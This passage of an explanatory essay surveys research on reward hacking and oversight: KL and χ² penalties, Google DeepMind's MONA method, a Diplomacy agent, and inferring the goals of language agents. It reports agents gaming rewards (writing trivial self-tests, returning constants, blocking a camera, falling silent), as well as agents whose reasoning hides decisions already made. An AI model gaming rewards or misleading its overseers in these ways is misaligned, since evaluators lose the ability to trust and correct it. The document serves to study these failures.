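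*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) reports the same problem outside text, in a robot experiment. A model that turns images and instructions into robot actions proposed several candidates at each choice. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favored those with overoptimistic scores. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. Soft selection among 75 candidates raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at its better settings, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

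*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers without changing the selection rule. This works if the penalty is small for answers the base model usually gives and large for unusual ones, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. Good but unusual answers also lose points, so the selected answers are somewhat less original.

These methods select from a fixed model's outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and can make it frequently produce behavior that would hardly ever appear among 75 samples from the original model.

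### Rare but enormous errors

A policy's average reward can change greatly even when its KL divergence from the base policy is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base policy's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding a given reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that reward increases. The proof for language models assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

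Suppose that, under the base policy, the chance of a judged value above t is 1/t³. A new policy could copy the base policy except once in 100,000 attempts, when it does something with a judged value above one million. This raises the average judged value by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors in judgment, the average true value hardly changes, because the new policy almost always does what the base policy would have done. If judged values instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

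The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also doesn't apply to ratings on a fixed scale, because a maximum score rules out a heavy tail. Developers could cap a reward model's output in the same way, but the cap can introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore differences in size among huge gains and losses.

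They also prove that true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if it has no upper limit and if true value and error are independent and both have light tails. The table for the KL penalty above is a case of this. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, true value follows a standard bell curve and the evaluator errs only on behavior within one standard deviation of the average, with errors of standard deviation 2. The average true value then never rises above 1, however high the judged value selected for, because the highest scores go to behavior with large errors, and the true value of that behavior is at most 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but their assumptions imply 1.

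To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly like a bell curve. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best result 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are independent of true value. They suspect that a dependence between the two explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward eventually fell.

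### When the base policy is an imitation

A developer may trust the people whose behavior the base policy imitates, but the base policy only approximates them. Suppose those people never delete a customer's files, but the imitation has a 1% chance of doing so because its training data didn't rule it out. A policy that matches the imitation exactly, including that 1% chance, has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the people.

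In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem gets serious in new situations. They assume an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and favors short ones. One such explanation is that people will act as they always have until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. This explanation and the explanation that people will keep acting as they always have fit all past data equally well.

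The predictor must therefore keep assigning this behavior some probability, which depends mainly on how many extra bits it takes to describe the event and the reward. A policy can adopt the behavior with a KL divergence of about that many bits, however long the behavior continues. More training data barely increases this divergence, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

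Real language models aren't ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a student, played by the same base model, answered in a positive tone. The teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program gave each empty answer a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget to start this silence and needed little more to continue it. With 10 nats, it did the same only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

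With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers are silent in this way even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from the imitation of it. When they lengthened the conversations without changing the budget, the teacher's replies were empty about as often as before at 10 nats and more often at 20, even though the budget per token was smaller. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a complete change over the whole conversation.

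The experiment shows that a KL limit can fail to keep behavior near human behavior. It doesn't show that evaluators lose the ability to judge a policy, since anyone reading the transcripts could see that a silent teacher is a bad one. The failure matters for judgment when the resulting behavior is harder to recognize than silence.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the trusted person. Under their assumptions, this probability very likely never exceeds the person's real one, so a policy is at least as close to the person as it is to the cautious imitation. When the plausible models disagree, the agent may have to stop and ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute this base policy efficiently, and an agent tied to human behavior may miss good strategies that no person would use.

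### Measuring where a policy ends up

Small changes to each action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a policy that gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less. Each dose looks like one the base policy might give, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

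Small changes to each dose can add up. Suppose the base policy's doses vary independently around an average, and a new policy lowers that average by a tenth of the doses' standard deviation. Each dose adds only 0.005 nats of divergence. After 1,000 doses, the total dose is lower by about three times the standard deviation of the base policy's total, although the average divergence per dose is still 0.005 nats.

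Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies reach each combination of state and action. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which grows much faster when a policy favors something the base policy rarely does. If V and J are a policy's average true and judged value, they prove that

(V(π) − V(π₀)) / σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ_J − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

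Here σ_V and σ_J are the standard deviations of true and judged value under the base policy, and ρ is the correlation between the two under that policy. The theorem requires that ρ be positive and that the new policy reach only combinations that the base policy sometimes reaches. If the right side is above zero, true value must have improved.

A policy that always does something the base policy does once in 100 attempts has a χ² of 99. If the base policy does it once in 10,000 attempts, χ² rises to 9,999, while KL divergence only doubles. The heavy-tail trick, which had a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, has a χ² of about 100 million. If rewards under the base policy have finite variance, a limit on χ² also limits how far the average reward can rise, so the trick no longer works.

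Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes in four simulated tasks, and compared χ² with KL divergence in a chatbot. To measure where a policy ends up, they trained a second network to tell its states and actions apart from the base policy's. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
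|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. In traffic control, for example, self-driving cars blocked highway on-ramps because this raised the average speed across all cars. Penalizing actions prevented this collapse in every task but brought no real improvement in blood sugar control or pandemic response. The chatbot's single answer counts as one action, so both kinds of penalty measure the same thing in that task. Its small gain from χ² is within the variation between runs.

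These results use the best penalty strength in each case, chosen by true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. Programs also assigned the rewards instead of human evaluators. Still, the advantage of measuring states should matter for language agents that use tools over many steps, where one altered command can change everything that follows.

### Playing Diplomacy with people

Staying near human behavior had a measured benefit in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's help to win. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied a version in which players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from moves. An agent that practices only against itself can develop habits that people don't understand or share.

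The agent Diplodocus maximized its expected score minus a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human players. Its developers entered two versions of it and two other agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
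|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger human penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker human penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of people, with no penalty on its own moves | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Practiced against itself without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the tournament clearly separates Diplodocus from DORA but not from BRBot. Much of the benefit may come from predicting how people play rather than from playing like them. Diplodocus chose its own moves with a very weak penalty for departing from human play, but it modeled other players as staying closer to human habits.

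The gap was larger in games among AI agents, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. An agent that started from human play but trained without a penalty scored 15%. Its moves drifted away from those of people during training, so starting from human play was not enough to keep it close to human play.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with. This suggests people could appreciate its play, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't test how accurately the experts judged individual moves.

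### Distance from data and surprise to an observer

The robot planner's trust region of predictability limits how surprising a path is to an observer, while a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from a base policy. If a policy always follows one trajectory and the base policy matches the observer's expectations, a KL limit would also limit surprise. In other cases, a policy can satisfy one limit and violate the other.

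A policy can have a low KL divergence from the base policy and still baffle people, because KL divergence is an average. If the policy does something incomprehensible once in 1,000 attempts and the base policy does it once in a million, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats. A limit on surprise would rule out that trajectory. A policy can also diverge a lot without surprising anyone. If the base policy is equally likely to answer a question in any of 1,000 ordinary ways, a policy that always picks the clearest one has a divergence of 6.9 nats.

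The base policy's behavior may also draw on far more expertise than the evaluator has. A language model learns from the writing of programmers, lawyers and mathematicians, and no single evaluator can follow all of it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged over 40% of answers even before RLHF, so a policy with zero divergence would have been just as hard for them to judge. Before relying on closeness, a developer would need to test whether evaluators can judge the base policy's behavior, then limit divergence over whole trajectories instead of averaging it over single steps.

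A comment on the online forum LessWrong about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that developers could also detect strange behavior by measuring how surprising a summary of the agent's actions is. Text made of individually likely words might still have an odd summary, while desirable behavior should have a more ordinary one. Judging the summary is also closer to how an observer thinks about a robot's goal than judging the probability of each word. The commenter notes that someone would first have to test whether strange behavior really does produce unlikely summaries.

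## Can an agent be limited to plans its evaluator can foresee?

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its base policy, whether or not people can judge what it does there. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind base the limit on what evaluators can judge. They compare the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. People can only guess whether strategies outside the beam are good. Research on "scalable oversight" tries to widen the beam with better tools and AI assistants. The DeepMind team instead removes the agent's incentive to use strategies outside the beam.

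Their training method is MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It rests on a distinction between two kinds of reward hacking:

- In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. A chatbot that flatters a user in a single reply is an example.
- In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. An agent might first block a sensor and then do what the sensor would have detected.

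A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to. A step can be as short as a mouse click or as long as a written report.

MONA addresses only multi-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues assume that single actions are easier to judge than long trajectories and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous.

### Two sources of foresight

In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a_i that maximizes

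r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected sum of the rewards from all later steps j, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much those rewards count. If a strange first move leads to a high reward ten steps later, training makes that move more common, even if nobody can explain why it worked.

MONA maximizes

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

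Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the approval, the evaluator's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count, which is the same as setting γ to zero. The optimization is therefore short-sighted (myopic), and training encourages planning only through the evaluator's forecast.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans if each step looks useful to the evaluator beforehand. It can also do things the evaluator wouldn't have thought of, because recognizing a good idea is often easier than having one. The agent may explain its idea before the evaluator rates it. RLHF for chatbots already works much like this when people rate single replies, so MONA makes the most difference for agents that act over many steps.

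Rating every step is not enough by itself. Many developers already do this, which they call process supervision, but ordinary training then adds the ratings to the score for the final result. The agent learns to follow a process that looks good and leads to a high final score, and a multi-step hack can do both.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the total reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert's, and is optimal if the expert is. But both results measure success by the reward the agent is trained on. When that reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack, and approval based on that policy would teach the agent to hack, so approval is useful only if it reflects what the evaluator wants.

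### Why outcomes must stay out of the forecast

An evaluator can spend thousands of hours researching what an action might lead to, but must not base approval on the actual result. Otherwise, the evaluator would reward a trick nobody foresaw if its result looked good.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the evaluator does | What limits it or goes wrong |
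|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the evaluator finished the task | Rules out plans the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether the action would help if the agent finished the task | The evaluator has to see why the action helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
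| Finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator return |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second method. The ranking rests mostly on argument, but an experiment with simulated loan decisions tested something close to the fourth. Agents given ordinary training learned a forbidden shortcut, and agents trained with MONA did not, except when the approval depended on how a fixed model finished the task.

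The rule can be applied with some common sense. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post about the work, a team member recommended showing the evaluator the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seemed safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

The paper's main theorem describes what each kind of training gives the agent a reason to influence. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective.

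Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a control incentive over every later state and reward. MONA counts only the current rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. It gains nothing by preparing a hack for a future step, but it still gains by making the evaluator overrate the current step, so the theorem doesn't rule out single-step hacking. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, and a trained network can pick up other tendencies.

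### Tests written to be passed

In the team's programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems. For each problem, it first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. This setup imitates work in which people rely on an AI system to help define success.

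A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests. It checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the problem. The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program, and the program lost 0.002 points per character to discourage long code. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 trusted tests for measuring true performance.

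The model was already good at these problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

Ten agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward in training than ten trained with MONA on the same rewards, but they did worse on the trusted tests.

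After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents' method was easy to see. When asked for a program that sorts a list, one agent wrote ten identical tests using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the ordinary agents' programs returned a constant. For the sorting task, the MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function.

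The tests had started to differ earlier. On a problem that required capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary agent wrote a correct program, but its tests contained only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary agent's narrower tests may have been an early sign of the hack, before it was clear in the training curves.

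This example uses the experiment's main rewards and invented results to show where the incentive comes from. Suppose the grader gives full marks to both thorough and trivial tests. The agent's 150-character program passes eight of ten thorough tests, while a 50-character program passes all ten trivial ones.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
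| Reward for the program | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Total that ordinary training credits to writing these tests | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total that MONA credits to writing these tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests by 0.40 points. MONA rewards trivial and thorough tests equally, so it doesn't teach the agent to write either kind. The good tests in the experiment must therefore have come partly from the model's existing habits. The agents trained with MONA sometimes tried trivial tests, but training didn't reinforce them. If thorough tests contained more mistakes and earned 0.09 points, MONA would slightly favor the trivial ones.

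This is good evidence that MONA can prevent a hack that the evaluator fails to notice, since the grader never looked at coverage. But the researchers designed the task to make this hack easy to learn and measure. They also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored this but settled on normal bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

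### The blocked camera

Two steps are too few to show how far ahead an agent can safely plan. To test longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the game ends when the camera sees it fall in. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

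Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended solution takes 8 moves and the hack takes 20, the intended solution scores 0.92 and the hack scores 1.80. Under the reward the designers want, the second box subtracts a point, so the hack would score −0.20.

The researchers based the approval on a calculation of how well a perfectly behaved agent could do from each position. With this approval, the agent that optimized only one step ahead pushed in a single box. As the researchers let the agent add up the game's rewards over more steps before the approval took over, it learned to block the camera.

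They also added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor forecaster. The one-step agent then behaved as intended less often, but even with a lot of noise, some longer horizon gave good performance without hacking. Finding that horizon required knowing when the agent was hacking, which evaluators may be unable to tell. Longer horizons stayed safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack needs.

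With no approval, the agent avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval, though it needed a longer horizon to solve the task. In another test, an agent that always blocked the camera stopped doing so after training with MONA. This shows that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as keep agents from discovering one.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the DeepMind team's released results for this game and replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One simple statistical model estimated the probability of intended behavior, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two.

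| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns use the original team's data, so they confirm its report but are not an independent rerun. In the third column, about 88% of attempts ended with neither a hack nor a success. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and most of these results come from a single run. Longer training might have led to success or to hacking.

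Heath's learned approval also used examples of hacking, so someone had to be able to recognize the hack. The perfect approval likewise came from an agent that already behaved well. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognize the hack, and the programming experiment tests this more directly than the camera game does. People didn't provide the approval in any of these experiments, so the results show what happens when an agent optimizes a given forecast over a short horizon, but not whether people can make good enough forecasts.

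### What remains unsolved

MONA does not remove the incentive to hack within a single step. In the programming task, some MONA agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to every test instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs, which is not part of MONA, removed the advantage of doing this. The penalty probably also strengthened the ordinary agents' tendency to write trivial tests, since those allowed shorter programs.

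Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect if the steps are small. They recommend making each step as large as evaluators can judge accurately, but too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. If a single step is a 50-page contract or a large change to a program, the evaluator may find it no easier to judge than a long trajectory. But if a step is only a single click, the evaluator can tell little about where the plan is going. For a computer-using agent, the team member in the discussion suggested steps of perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions.

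MONA also gives up good strategies that the evaluator can't foresee. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. A MONA agent will usually score lower than an ordinary agent on the reward used in training, so a developer needs a separate, trusted measure to find out whether it is better.

Even perfect optimization doesn't rule out multi-step hacks, because the steps that look best to the evaluator one at a time might happen to add up to a hack. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the total reward. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91 points and one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. This makes it hard to prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks, although Farquhar and colleagues consider finding a hack by accident much less dangerous than searching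 for one.

An agent might also develop long-term goals that its training never rewarded, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. It could then take a step now that commits it to its own plan later. Google DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes defenses against a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, such as limiting its access and passing suspicious outputs to stronger monitors.

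### Is it worth the cost?

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined the same idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), before it was called MONA. Byrnes agreed that it would stop training from reinforcing attempts to gain power in the real world, but expected it to greatly limit what highly capable systems could do.

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end when they press Send. Their boss judges them only on whether sending the email seemed like a good idea. Even lazy real employees care a little about next week's meeting, but a MONA agent has no reason to care about an email's consequences beyond those its boss can predict. It also has little reason to take a step that makes sense only to someone who knows the whole project, unless the boss is willing to do almost as much work to evaluate that step as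 the project has taken so far.

Byrnes also thinks the agent is likely to develop long-term goals. The evaluator's forecasts depend on what will probably happen, so an agent that cares about the future may be better at winning approval. Training would then make the agent care more about the future, not less. Its long-term goals would become apparent only in a new situation where they conflicted with the evaluator's approval, and by then it could be too late to correct the agent.

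A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post asked whether agents would learn to impress the evaluator without getting anything done. A team member replied that fairly weak agents should recover from mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, the next sensible step is to go back, and the evaluator can approve that. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still book the table. This reply is less reassuring if the agent is better at persuading than the evaluator is at judging.

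Another commenter asked why the AI system that gives the approval shouldn't choose the actions itself. MONA is worth using only if the agent finds better steps than its evaluator would, and the evaluator can recognize that they are better. The team answered that true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, so the agents had learned something useful. In the programming task, though, only the agent had instructions to be a bad programmer, so its evaluator was the stronger of the two. Comparing the agent directly with an evaluator that chooses its own actions would answer the question better.

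Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They advised better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

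Reward hacking has since become easier to find in agents that use tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, hacked substantially more often. This strengthens the case for changing how developers train agents. But even in a long task, a hack can take just one step, and MONA wouldn't prevent hacks of that kind, so the comparison doesn't show how much MONA would help.

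A single reward at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps mattered. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by using the final outcome to work out how much credit each step deserves. MONA forbids using outcomes this way, so an evaluator's forecast would have to be very good to make up for the lost information.

Much of the testing that could settle this question has not been done. The DeepMind team tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. Its core members then moved on to other projects. More than a year later, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which presents a different remedy, still listed reward hacking across several turns as future work.

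## What carries over from robots to language agents?

To judge whether an agent's next step will help, an evaluator needs some idea of what the agent is trying to do. Roboticists have formulas for this kind of inference, but they developed and tested them mostly on people watching short movements toward a few objects. A language agent is a language model that works through tools, for example by searching files, running commands and reading the results. Its situation differs from the robot's in most of the respects that the formulas depend on:

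| | Typical robot study | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Two or three objects in view | Anything the agent could bring about |
| Efficient action | A short path | No agreed measure of effort |
| Trajectory | One movement lasting seconds | Up to thousands of steps of text, commands and results |
| Moment of judgment | During the movement | Often after the work is finished |
| Communication | The movement itself | The agent also describes its work in words |

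### A coding agent edits the test file

A developer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes one of a program's tests fail. The agent's first action is to edit the file that contains the tests. In this invented example, the developer considers two possible goals:

| | Fix the bug | Make the test pass by any means |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of editing the test file first | 0.05 | 0.6 |
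| Product | 0.045 | 0.06 |
| Probability afterward | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Bayes' rule works here just as it does for a robot arm, but the numbers in the second row are harder to get. The robot formulas calculate them from the size of the detour. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends this idea from paths to plans made up of separate actions. If all actions are weighted equally, its method divides the number of steps in the shortest plan for a goal by the number in the shortest plan that includes the observed actions. If fixing the bug takes 200 steps and the edit adds one, this ratio is 200/201, or about 0.995, so the edit hardly counts against the honest goal. The edit is suspicious because of what it could do to the test, which a count of steps doesn't capture.

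The developer must therefore estimate the probabilities from experience, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Some programmers begin by adding a test that reproduces the bug. If the agent does this too, so that the probability of a test edit under the honest goal is 0.3 instead of 0.05, the probability of the second goal falls from 0.57 to 0.18. Reading the edit would usually resolve the question faster than refining the estimate, because adding a test looks quite different from deleting one.

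### When neither goal fits

Next, the agent copies a file of passwords to another folder. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 under either goal, the observation doesn't favor one over the other. The developer's probabilities remain 0.57 and 0.43, although both goals now explain the agent's behavior very poorly.

The "unknown" explanation that Sreedharan and colleagues added to the robot model would help. Suppose the developer gives it a starting probability of 1%, subtracted from the honest goal's probability, and assumes that under this explanation the agent is equally likely to take any of 20 kinds of action. After the agent edits the test file, the probability of the unknown explanation is below 1%. After the agent copies the passwords, it rises to about 70%.

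This works only because the example sorts actions into kinds. A robot on a grid has four possible moves, so random behavior gives each a probability of one quarter. A language agent can type any string of characters, and if all strings are equally likely, each has a probability near zero. Even a sinister command would then be far more probable from an agent fixing a bug than from random typing, so the observer would never favor the unknown explanation. Someone has to decide which actions count as the same kind, and that choice affects how quickly the observer becomes suspicious.

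A developer who sees a high probability for "unknown" learns that the list of goals is wrong, but not what the agent is doing. The sensible response is to pause the agent, withhold approval and look for further explanations. A language model can help find them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a method in which a language model proposes what an agent might prefer and estimates how likely each action would be under each proposal. The method then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the proposals.

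Some behavior may follow from a habit instead of a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the observer's hypotheses are short programs, such as "when asked to fix a bug, open the tests first". A language model writes the candidate programs, and the method favors those that best predict the observed actions.

Neither method guarantees that the true explanation is on the new list. People may also find an innocent explanation for any behavior, as they did when they invented purposes for HERB's erratic movements. A new explanation deserves more trust if it also predicts what the agent does next.

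### Do language agents act efficiently?

People watching a robot infer its goal by assuming that it pursues the goal efficiently. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how well this assumption fits GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square. Some maps had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key.

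An observer who expected efficiency would conclude that getting the key was one of the model's goals. Perhaps it was in some sense, but the model may also have been following a habit, since keys usually matter in puzzles like this. The model also made more inefficient moves on larger and more obstructed maps. A detour on a hard task is therefore weaker evidence of a different goal than the same detour on an easy one, and no single value of the strictness multiplier β would fit both. Arghal and colleagues note that one can identify an agent's goal from its behavior under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally, but that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language agents.

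Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model on a map where the key did open a door. They estimated from some of the model's moves how much it valued each position, then used these values to predict its other moves. The predictions were right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The same technique recovered the preferences of an optimal planner much better. In three cases the paper describes, the model tried to move in a direction that it correctly reported was blocked when asked separately. Knowing what an agent believes and prefers may therefore not be enough to predict what it does.

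More capable models may be easier to predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models to make decisions that depended on one unknown fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each case. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for how strongly the model believed the fact, then used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

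This is good evidence that treating a capable model as having beliefs can be useful. But Smolin and Wilder's observer was a statistical model trained on thousands of answers to short questions, each of which depended on a yes-or-no fact. A developer sees a coding agent go through a task once and has to infer what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Reading a long record afterward

Coding agents can now work for hours or days. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that these agents leave long, messy text records that nobody designed for people to read, and that researchers have no shared vocabulary for what agents do. They propose a vocabulary of 10 broad actions, such as planning and retrieving information, divided into 46 narrower actions and 120 detailed categories. A language model can apply these labels to a record and summarize each part of it.

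Labels like these could provide the kinds of action needed for the "unknown" explanation. They can't replace the labels in Zhang and colleagues' robot study, which recorded whether people saw a purpose in each action. Gao and colleagues' scheme counts running a command as executing something even if the command is pointless.

The robot legibility score gives extra weight to early moments, which is still useful to someone who supervises an agent live and can stop it. Someone who reads the record afterward knows how the task ended and can search the record or rerun the tests, so an early clue matters less than a harmful step in the middle that is easy to miss. But this reader may also decide in hindsight that they would have expected a successful step, as HERB's partners did.

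A language model's early steps may also be a poor guide to what it will do later. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that a model's plans shift as its own text accumulates. A robot arm that starts toward a cup usually has a fixed target, whereas a language agent's first steps may reflect a plan it soon drops.

Language agents can also explain themselves, as can robots that speak. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) worked out which parts of a plan a robot should mention. Their robot mentions the actions that most increase the probability a listener gives to its true plan. In a warehouse, it starts with "I will grab a red circle" rather than saying it will go to the central corridor, which it might do under many plans. The formula that scores its statements gives false ones minus infinity, so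 the robot never makes them. The formula assumes that the listener knows how the robot plans.

Neither assumption is safe for a language agent. If evaluators reward reports that sound good, training can favor false ones. Even without deception, an agent can make a decision before its text shows it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its written reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the model had settled on its move before the announcement in all but about one, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A person reading the reasoning would see the model apparently still weighing its options after it had already chosen.

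### Measuring what people expect

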